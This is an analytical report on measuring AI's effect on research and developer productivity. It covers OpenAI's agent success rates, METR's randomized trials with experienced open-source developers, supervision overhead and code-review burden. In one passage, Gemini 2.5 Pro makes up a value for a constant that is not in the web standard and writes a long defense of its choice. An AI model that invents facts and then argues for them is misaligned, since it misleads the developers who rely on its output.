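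As agents improve, people also trust them with harder tasks, which holds the success rate down. Suppose a team has 100 tasks of about three hours each. In March it delegates the 30 that look most promising, and the agent completes 15. By October the agent is much better, so the team delegates 90 and the agent completes 45. The success rate is 50% both times, although the agent now does three times as much of the team's work.

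OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this shift, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers also delegate more in total. The median researcher's daily use of agent computing rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at OpenAI's list prices. As OpenAI notes, part of the increase may come from more expensive models or changes in how the agents work, but researchers are very unlikely to be delegating the same set of tasks as before.

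Better models must account for some of the rise in success, since benchmark horizons grew several times over between March and October. Giving March's model a sample of October's tasks, with the code and files restored to their original state, would show how much. That would be laborious, and impossible for tasks that depended on a live training run. Publishing the success rate and share of tasks for each kind of work in both months would be easier, and would let others repeat the calculation in the table.

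The rates also exclude tasks that people don't delegate. If researchers delegate a third of their three-hour tasks and agents finish 46% of those, agents finish about 15% of all three-hour tasks. High-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output in August, so it hardly affects the success rates, even if agents would do it badly.

People also influence the results before an agent starts. A researcher with a two-day job can split it into four half-day tasks, decide what each should produce, and give them to four agents. If all goes well, the records will contain four medium-length tasks and no human intervention, even though deciding how to split the job may have been the hardest part.

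### Estimating outcomes and task lengths

A classifier must judge after the fact whether a task succeeded, and often there is no clear answer. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones, as OpenAI did in September, gives a success rate of 57% (40 out of 70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The uncertain tasks are unlikely to be a random sample, because they probably include many that require judgment, such as proposing an experiment or interpreting an odd result, and agents tend to be weaker on these.

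The classifier also makes mistakes, which distort low success rates more than high ones. If it passes 15% of failed tasks and rejects 5% of successful ones, a true success rate of 35% would appear as 43% and a true rate of 80% as 79%. OpenAI's September report does not give an error rate for its classifier. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge scored new models much too highly on freelance projects, but it had to inspect designs and 3D files. OpenAI's classifier deals mostly with code and experiments, where tests and logs provide more evidence.

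Some errors take time to find. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. An assessment made when the model finished writing could easily have counted all of them as successes.

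Task lengths are estimates too, since nobody timed people doing the same tasks by hand. If the estimate draws on the record of the agent's work, the outcome may influence it. The same job may look like an hour's work for a person if the agent finished it neatly in ten minutes, but half a day's work if the agent failed after a long, confused attempt. This would move failures into the longer bands and make the success rate appear to fall more steeply with task length than it really does.

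### Comparison with a benchmark curve

OpenAI's bands address the same question as METR's time-horizon curve, but the tasks and the judge are different. OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks as the need arose, and an AI classifier judged at least the September results.

The table below compares the two. It assumes a horizon of 40 hours, in line with the update by Kinniment and colleagues, and the slope of 0.6 from earlier examples. It also treats every task as being in the middle of its band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). The last column also depends on an assumption about whose hours the estimates refer to.

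| Estimated human time | OpenAI, unaided, October 2026 | Benchmark curve, if the hours are a newcomer's | Benchmark curve, if the hours are a staff member's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 91% | 45–71% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 84% | 31–57% |

Benchmark task lengths are the hours a newcomer to the code would need. If OpenAI's estimates also assume a newcomer, its agents do far worse than the curve predicts. But a company's researchers know its code, and an estimate of how long a task "would take a human" may well refer to one of them. If newcomers to OpenAI's code are slower than its researchers by the ratio METR found for its own code, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 2.8 hours would take a newcomer 14 to 51 hours. The curve predicts a success rate of 45% to 71% for tasks of that length, which would put OpenAI's 46% barely within the range.

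The ratio comes from a handful of issues at one organisation, so the last column is a rough illustration. Still, it is unknown whose working time defines a task's length, and a difference in that reference person could explain most of the gap between OpenAI's records and the benchmark curve, even without messiness, overly lenient tests or a faulty classifier. A company could remove much of this uncertainty by asking researchers how long a sample of the tasks they delegated would have taken them, and by having newcomers attempt a few of those tasks.

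Other differences affect the comparison in both directions. A benchmark agent gets no help if it goes wrong, and OpenAI's figures likewise exclude tasks where someone intervened, even trivially. But a researcher can give an agent extra information in the first request, which a benchmark agent never gets. Researchers may also interrupt an agent that would have recovered by itself, because waiting would waste their time.

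### Anthropic's and Google's figures

Anthropic measures how much of its work AI does, not how often delegated tasks succeed. By its estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and the ratings come partly from Claude.

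The two measures can give very different results for the same company. If staff delegate a tenth of their work and agents succeed at 90% of it, an OpenAI-style success rate is 90%, while an Anthropic-style share of all work is about 9%. Changes in delegation affect Anthropic's measure less, since work that people keep for themselves still counts in the total. But its criterion is looser, because a task can count even if the agent needed human input. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude clearly led that task, but a strict count of human interventions might exclude it because the engineer had to answer a question.

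Google's internal data resemble OpenAI's more closely. Naam takes them from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model from October 2026, and compares both companies' task lengths at 80% success with forecasts. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress, is 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. If he used about the same date for both companies, their 80% task lengths must be nearly equal.

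OpenAI's published rates give a rough idea of how long that is. A time-horizon curve through its two October bands reaches 50% success at about 2 hours 15 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is far below the shortest band, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Google's figures would be similar, though the two companies may define a task, its length and its success differently.

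Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated end to end, though some components are being automated with humans still involved. OpenAI describes a broad internal impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as significant. If agents made half of a project ten times faster, the whole project would take 55% as long. If they did the same for only a tenth of it, the project would take 91% as long, a gain that would be hard to detect amid the normal variation in research progress.

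## Randomized trials with experienced developers

A randomized trial can measure how much time AI saves, which OpenAI's records of its agents can't show. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, but afterward they believed it had saved them time.

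### Real tasks and a coin flip

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and most had more than ten years' experience as software engineers. The projects included scikit-learn and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, a project was ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The projects generally set strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

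Each developer listed issues in their project and split any that would take much longer than two hours into smaller pieces. They forecast how long each issue would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue.

METR's developers defined each task before they knew which tools they would have, which helps avoid a problem with some earlier trials of real work. Those trials measured output, such as lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into several.

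On 136 issues, the developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR supplied subscriptions and a short training session. On the other 110 issues, they could use search engines but not generative AI, including AI autocomplete. In both conditions, they recorded their screens, submitted their changes for the project's usual review, and reported how long they had actively worked before and after that review.

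### How METR estimated the effect

Issues vary so much in size that a coin flip can easily give one condition the longer ones. That happened here to a small degree. The developers had forecast that the AI-allowed issues would take 116 minutes each by hand, on average, and the others 106. METR corrected for this with an equation:

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F

T is the time an issue took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The coefficient β is the difference in log time between two issues with the same forecast, one with AI allowed and one without, and the proportional change in task time is e^β − 1. If two issues each take 90 minutes, but the developer had forecast 60 minutes for the AI-allowed issue and 90 for the other, the pair still raises β, because the developer exceeded the forecast only when AI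 was allowed.

AI-allowed issues took 34% longer on average, or about 22% longer after dividing out the difference in forecasts. The equation gives 19%, probably because logarithms reduce the influence of a few very long issues.

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.174 with a standard error of about 0.08. A true effect of zero is a little over two standard errors away, so the trial is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a slowdown. A true time saving of 20% is about five standard errors away, so the trial is much better evidence that AI didn't save these developers 20% of their time than that it slowed them by 20%.

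### What people expected

The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. In a survey at the end, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. For an issue that would take two hours without AI, they expected to need about 91 minutes with it, later estimated 96, and actually needed 143.

Outside experts' predictions were further off. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown.

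The developers badly misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they predicted fairly well which issues would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not AI was allowed. They also had some idea of where AI would help. It did not slow them down on issues where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew steadily as the expected saving shrank.

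The trial is a good reason to distrust surveys of AI users. Its developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI but were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated the effect by a factor of about 1.5. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. If they exaggerated as much as the trial's developers, the true range would be 0.9 to 1.3. That correction is crude, because METR (2026) asked about value and speed separately and the respondents had newer tools, but METR also doubts the size of the reported gains.

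### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues at METR looked for causes in recordings, interviews, surveys and subsets of the data. They considered 21 possible explanations and found support for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, so each finding is tentative.

Four of the five supported explanations concern the match between the developers and the AI:

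- The developers knew their projects very well. They lost more time on issues of a kind they had often done before, and on issues that needed little outside reference material.
- The projects were large and complex. Developers described agents that made strange edits in unrelated parts of the code, which then took time to find and remove.
- The AI lacked tacit context. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, and found this kind of knowledge very hard to pass on to the model.
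- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the code away and wrote it by hand.

AI did help developers with things they didn't know well. One who was new to Git hooks (small programs that run automatically when a developer saves a change) estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a testing function in their own project.

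The fifth explanation is overconfidence. The developers were free to ignore AI on any issue, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping and didn't realize it was wasting their time.

The six explanations that METR more or less ruled out were mostly flaws in the experiment itself. The slowdown survived every check of this kind:

| Check | Change in task time |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
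| Without 25 early issues that METR assigned by a different random method | +20% |
| Only developers who used similar editors in both conditions | +24% |
| Only developers who finished every issue they had committed to | +21% |
| Extreme assumptions about changes that nobody had reviewed yet | +14% to +23% |
| Length of the screen recordings as the measure of time | +25% |

Developers mostly followed the rules on AI use. They used AI on 3 of the 54 recorded issues where it was not allowed, and did not use it on about 16% of the recorded issues where it was allowed. The Claude Sonnet models they used were among the best available for coding in early 2025.

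Some possible explanations for the slowdown remain unresolved. Developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier, since some found it less tiring with AI and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may also have done more on each issue, which would make the extra time partly worthwhile. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and more code isn't necessarily more work done. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

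### Too little practice, too few people, unusual projects

Critics of the trial mostly objected that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models, most of them for tens or hundreds of hours.

METR replies that practice made no visible difference within the trial. Developers with earlier Cursor experience were slowed about as much as the rest, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues hardly changed the result. Developers' speed did not clearly improve over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI, so the critics may be right that the benefits come later, but one developer is too little evidence to tell. METR also points out another possible explanation, that someone who relies on AI for long enough gets slower without it.

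The maintainer of jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates a web browser in JavaScript, took part in the trial and doubted that inexperience with coding agents mattered much. This developer had hardly used them before but found them easy to learn, and said the problem was the work they produced. When asked to write many similar tests, the agent did not follow the conventions in neighbouring files, left out the link to the issue each test covered and added needless comments. The maintainer refined the instructions until the agent got several tests in a row right, but it would then go wrong again, and the maintainer had to start a new session with the same instructions.

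The models also did badly at implementing web standards, even though these are precise documents that might seem easy to translate into code. They tended to write from memory of older standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a numbered constant that isn't in the current standard, made up a value for it, and wrote a long defense of the choice.

Looking back, the maintainer could see how AI had slowed the work while making it feel faster. They found coaxing an agent through repetitive work more fun than typing it out, while the tasks without AI were focused work on familiar code. The maintainer expected real gains from running several agents at once, which the trial's developers didn't do.

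One developer's experience can't show the size of the effect, because task times vary so much. The jsdom maintainer forecast 30 minutes for a performance problem that took over four hours with AI. Without AI, a bug fix forecast at 20 minutes took six minutes. With about 15 issues per developer, any individual result could be off by a factor of almost two, so one participant's measured time saving of 38% is weak evidence. That developer's advice is reasonable, though. It was to avoid handing a problem to the agent and hoping it succeeds, and to avoid losing focus while it works.

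The second objection, that 16 people are too few, is less serious than it sounds because each developer worked both with and without AI. Differences in speed between developers therefore don't distort the comparison, and the number of issues, 246, determines its precision. Twelve of the 16 developers were slower with AI. If AI slowed every developer by 19% and the remaining variation were chance, about 11 would have appeared slower, so the results show no clear sign that AI helped some developers and hurt others.

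The small sample is a bigger problem when predicting what would happen in other settings. The reanalysis *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings about as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the probability that AI slows people down on average is 66% to 79%, and a repeat of the trial could find anything from a 55% time saving to a 193% slowdown. The range is wide mostly because of the assumption, not METR's data, but it seems about right for applying the result to a different kind of team.

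METR largely accepts the third objection, that the projects were unusual. Becker and colleagues say that their developers and projects do not represent most software work, and that their results are consistent with large time savings on new, small or unfamiliar projects. The tasks were also shorter than these developers' normal work, because METR had asked for pieces of two hours or less. Short, well-defined tasks may suit an agent, but they suit an expert even better, so it's unclear which way their length affected the result.

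Mature projects with demanding maintainers are still an important setting, and they combine most of the difficulties described in earlier sections. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted some of this trial's issues alone, and none of the work METR reviewed was ready to merge. It would therefore have been surprising if the same model had made the maintainers much faster.

### The follow-up that METR doesn't trust

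METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among developers. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 others joined, from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They did over 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and METR paid them $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in task time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
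| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the returning developers went from clearly losing time to probably saving it in under a year. Their result differs from the original by more than two standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the change, although the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16. The new developers' result is more precise and is indistinguishable from no effect.

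However, METR calls these data an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), mostly because of selection effects. The developers had come to like AI so much that they did not take part as the experiment required.

A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose, and some refused to join the trial. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial is missing the people AI may help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing, but it thinks their rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals.

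Among the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Withholding such tasks can make the trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31%. If the developer withheld those three tasks, the measured saving would be 10%.

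A similar bias arises after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mainly abandon the long tasks, the ones they finish without AI are shorter on average, which makes working without AI look faster than it is.

The time measurements had also become doubtful, because some developers now ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy. For example, a developer might spend five minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes and then spend ten minutes checking the result, on a task that would have taken an hour by hand. The time saved is 75% if the developer reports only the 15 minutes of active work, but 8% if they report all 55 minutes. METR's developers found it hard to say how long they had spent on such tasks.

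Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is, so METR regards the measured savings as a likely lower bound. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the distortion, but that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI.

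Two other complications could push the estimate either way. Some developers said that the finished code differed in quality, documentation or tests depending on whether they had used AI. Having agents also led some to choose more tasks that agents do well. Time savings on such tasks may overstate the benefit, because a developer who uses AI to build a tool in one hour instead of ten has saved 90% of the time, but may never have thought the tool worth even two hours. METR's researchers have since distinguished between the gain on tasks people did before they had AI, the gain on tasks they choose once they have it, and the gain in the value of their work.

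The first trial would be hard to repeat now for the same reasons. It worked because developers in early 2025 were willing to put AI aside half the time. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or none. Assigning people this way removes the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but it gives AI enthusiasts even more reason to stay away, and differences between people make the results noisier.

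### Trials where everyone does the same task

Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing one task for all participants. AI has generally saved time in these trials. In 2024, Elise Paradis and colleagues at Google reported that developers finished a coding task about 21% faster with AI. In an earlier experiment, developers using AI wrote a very basic JavaScript web server 56% faster.

Becker and colleagues point out that such tasks are artificial. The web server resembles a lot of code in models' training data, and the participants could see the automatic tests it had to pass. A set task also removes most of an expert's advantage, because no participant has years of experience with the code. Paradis and colleagues did not disclose which models they used, but their trial was published in 2024, so the models can't have been better than those METR's developers used in 2025. The time saved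 at Google and the slowdown in METR's trial therefore probably come from differences in the tasks and the participants' knowledge of the code, not from differences in the AI.

In November 2026, METR piloted a trial with a fixed task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released about four months later. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

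Nobody had to work without AI, so AI enthusiasts had no reason to stay away, and nobody could withhold a task. But the result is for a single task, and one that suits agents particularly well because they can measure the effect of every change, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. Counting only active human time also favours a model that can work usefully while the person is away, although a manager with expensive researchers may care about exactly that.

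Most importantly, the pilot compares two models and has no group without AI. The total time saved depends on how much Opus 4.6 changed people's speed on this task, which the pilot didn't measure. If people with Opus 4.6 were 1.5 times as fast as by hand, people with Fable 5 were 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people as much as the 2025 tools slowed METR's maintainers, people with Fable 5 were only 1.5 times as fast as by hand.

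## The human time that AI assistance costs

An agent that usually succeeds can still save little time because of supervision overhead, which is the time people spend instructing it, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its work.

### How often an agent has to succeed

The expected time for a task that a person hands to an agent is a simple sum:

expected time = instructing + waiting + reviewing + (chance of failure × time to redo the task)

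Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and delegating it to an AI agent takes 5 minutes of instructing, 10 of waiting and 10 of reviewing. The person spends those 25 minutes whether or not the agent succeeds, and must still do the task by hand if it fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, the expected time is 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 minutes, a saving of 5 minutes. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the expected time is 67 minutes, longer than doing the task by hand. The break-even success rate is the overhead divided by the time needed to do the task by hand, here 25/60, or 42%.

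| Agent's success rate | Expected time if the person just waits | Expected time if the person does other work meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 50% | 55 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 70% | 43 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 90% | 31 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 100% | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |

Using the waiting time for other work lowers the break-even rate to 15/60, or 25%. The actual gain is smaller, because people need time to refocus each time they switch. If switching away and switching back take 3 minutes each, only 4 of the 10 minutes are left for other work, and the break-even rate is 35%.

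The bottom row of the table shows that even with an agent that never fails, a person who just waits while it works is at most 2.4 times as fast as by hand. Once an agent is reliable, shortening the review saves about as much time as improving the agent. In this example, raising the success rate from 90% to 100% saves 6 minutes, and halving the review time saves 5.

The same calculation shows when to give up. Trying again takes another 25 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if the second attempt has at least a 42% chance of success. But tasks that fail once tend to fail again. Among tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, a third always succeeded, a third always failed and a third were inconsistent. If the inconsistent third succeed half the time, the first attempt at a random task has a 50% chance of success. Two-thirds of the tasks that fail once will always fail, however, so a second attempt has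 only about a 17% chance. It would save 10 minutes on average and take 25. The developer in METR's trial who lost an hour to one issue this way probably passed the point where retrying was worthwhile early on.

This calculation assumes that failed work is worthless and that the reviewer catches every failure, and either assumption can be wrong. If a failed attempt needs only 26 minutes of repair, as METR's reviewers estimated for patches that had passed their tests, the expected time at 50% success falls from 55 minutes to 38. If the person skips the review and each failure takes three hours to fix later, the expected time at 50% success is 105 minutes, compared with 55 with a review. At 95% success it is 24 minutes, compared with 28 with a review. People who review less as agents improve may therefore be acting sensibly, provided they are right about the success rate and about how long a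 missed failure takes to fix.

### Where the time went in METR's trial

The first METR trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, is the best source on what supervision overhead consists of. Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing, at intervals of about ten seconds, in 128 screen recordings totalling 143 hours. They dropped recordings with broken video, forbidden AI use or a length that didn't match the reported working time, which left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours.

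When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, and instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Their idle time, when nothing was happening on the screen, also rose somewhat. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it.

These shares look small next to the complaints about them. But on a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, and so 119 with AI, they come to about 15 minutes, before counting any prompting or extra idleness. The developers saved less than their total overhead on writing and searching, or they would not have ended up slower. (The recordings cover only some of the issues, so the arithmetic is rough.)

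One developer never waited more than about 20 seconds for the AI. Another said that larger restructurings took a couple of minutes, and a third used Twitter while waiting.

Much of the reviewing went into code that developers didn't keep. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and after rejecting one, they either tried a different prompt or reverted the changes. Accepted code also needed work. In Becker and colleagues' exit survey, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-written code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

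The acceptance rate shows why a tool that writes code in seconds can fail to save time. Most of the remaining work was reading and judging code, and these developers had high standards. The rate doesn't measure how often suggestions were correct, since a developer may reject a correct one for its style or accept a wrong one and fix it.

The trial also did not record how long reviewers spent on the changes. It counted only the developers' own work after their project's review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without (not a statistically significant difference). If AI-written changes take colleagues longer to read, AI added more time than the 19% measured.

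### Review by maintainers

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this hidden extra work in open-source projects after GitHub introduced Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. The June 2021 preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 projects in those five languages with 1,095 in languages such as Java and C++, over the year before and the year after the preview's release. They used only projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's owner, because its staff were among the few people with early access.

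The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of changes) and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Pull requests needed 2.4% more follow-up changes before projects accepted them. The most active quarter of contributors, who do most of the reviewing, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits.

The increase in reviewing, the most obvious explanation for experts coding less, looks too small to account for the whole drop. Suppose a core developer spends ten hours a week reviewing and twenty coding. Reviewing 6.5% more adds 39 minutes, while coding 19% less frees almost four hours. Either each review took much longer than before, or something else cut the experts' coding, such as less active contributors taking over the simple jobs. The data also showed only which languages Copilot supported, not who used it. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests,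 and it concerns autocomplete from 2021, which is very different from an agent.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* has better data on Copilot use because it draws on GitHub's own records. Copilot raised projects' code contributions by 5.9%, and developers spent 8% more time coordinating, with more discussion of the code. The direction is the same, and the effects are modest.

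Agents produce larger changes than autocomplete does. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It identified the adopters by looking for Cursor's configuration files.

| Outcome after adopting Cursor | Average change | How long it lasted |
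|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +29% | Two months, with three to five times the usual amount in the first |
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | Two months, with +55% in the first |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30% | Persisted |
| Code complexity | +42% | Persisted |

He et al. conclude that quality assurance is a major bottleneck for early adopters because complex code slows down later work, but their estimates support a milder claim. Their coefficient of −0.72 means that a doubling of complexity is associated with about 39% fewer lines added the next month. (Their text gives 64.5%, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The 42% rise they observed would then cut output by about 22%, far too little to cancel the early burst. They think some developers also got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it, and output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing its configuration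 files. They did not measure time spent reviewing.

By 2026, agents were opening pull requests, often on behalf of people the maintainers had never met. Contributions had become almost effortless to produce, but somebody still had to read them. According to Xu and colleagues, the project behind the widely used tool cURL stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were taking up reviewers' time without identifying real problems.

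Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Few of the respondents' objections were to AI itself. They wanted a change of limited size, a reason for it that fits the project, evidence that it works beyond passing the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the contributor skipped. Many said they would then postpone the change, pass it to someone else or reject it, though what they do on a busy day may be less orderly.

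Rahman and colleagues also collect evidence on actual behaviour:

- In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.
- In 294 projects, one-time contributors had their changes merged about 18% less often than the researchers predicted from earlier trends, which suggests that maintainers have become warier of strangers.
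- Of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, 118 had a policy on AI contributions. Most of these allowed them, but 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required disclosure.

Other records seem to show the opposite. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, with less discussion. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. The quick merges may have happened because the changes were easy, because reviewers were careless, or because the developer had checked the code before submitting it. The researchers warn that whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

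In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human work. So some of the time people saved in 2025 by skipping review was temporary, and reviewing agents' code became a larger job as the habit of reviewing it spread. Another team followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less as they got used to agents, so it's unclear whether reviews are as thorough as they used to be.

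### Estimating savings from transcripts

Randomized trials have become hard to run, so METR tried an easier method in February 2026. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January. The transcripts record everything the user typed and the agent did. GPT-5 read a condensed version of each and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Failed attempts and work that exists only because of the agent, such as setting it up, counted as zero.

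The researcher also used the transcripts to estimate the time with AI, dividing each day into 10-minute windows and counting every window in which the person typed something to an agent. Several sessions in the same window counted once. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with AI gives a time savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The model's estimates of human time were probably too high. Compared with 34 staff estimates, they were typically within a factor of two to three, and most were higher. GPT-5 also tended to assume success when a user simply left a session. When METR asked several staff how much faster they had been, every answer was below the calculated figure. Even those answers may be too high, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their own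 gains.

The method also misses some of the time people spend supervising the AI. Suppose someone spends a minute typing a request at 10:00, reads the result from 10:20 to 10:50 and types an approval at 10:55. They have spent over half an hour on the task, but the method counts only 20 minutes because they typed in two 10-minute windows. On a two-hour task, this gives a factor of 6 instead of about 3.5. The method can also overstate the time, since a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as 10 minutes. It doesn't count the time colleagues spend reviewing the result.

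Even a correct factor would overstate the gain in output, for several reasons:

- People do things with AI that they would not otherwise have bothered with. Of eight pull requests that one staff member labelled, 3.5 were work of this kind, and they made up about 47% of the estimated human time. If that work were worth nothing, a factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1.
- The transcripts leave out everything people did without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings. The day then contains 20 hours' worth of work, a gain of 2.5. But if the job needs an hour of meetings for every hour's worth of code, eight hours of the old work now takes five, and the gain is 1.6.
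- Staff do the work they specialise in, so they would have needed less time by hand than the generic engineer whom GPT-5 had in mind.

Epoch AI applied a version of the method to pull requests, rather than transcripts, from the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. It also warns that some of the code would have been too much work to write without AI, so the estimated effort of writing it by hand is a poor measure of its value.

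Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. That condition matters a great deal, since Cursor's adopters ended up with more complicated code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions.

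### Running several agents at once

If the agent works for long enough, a person can start a second one instead of waiting. The person's attention then limits how many tasks get done. In the example from the start of this section, each task needs 15 minutes of attention and 10 minutes of the agent's time. Two agents are enough to keep one person fully occupied, and that person can finish at most four tasks an hour, however many agents are running. A faster agent doesn't raise this limit, but cutting the review from 10 minutes to 5 raises it to six tasks an hour.

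One person can run more agents at once when the tasks are longer. If each agent works alone for an hour and then needs 25 minutes of attention, one person can keep about 3.4 agents busy (an 85-minute cycle divided by 25 minutes of attention).

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft's research organization who regularly run agents in parallel, most commonly three at a time. The developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agents at once, 49% with a single agent and 6% without AI. They usually started another agent to fill the time while waiting for the first.

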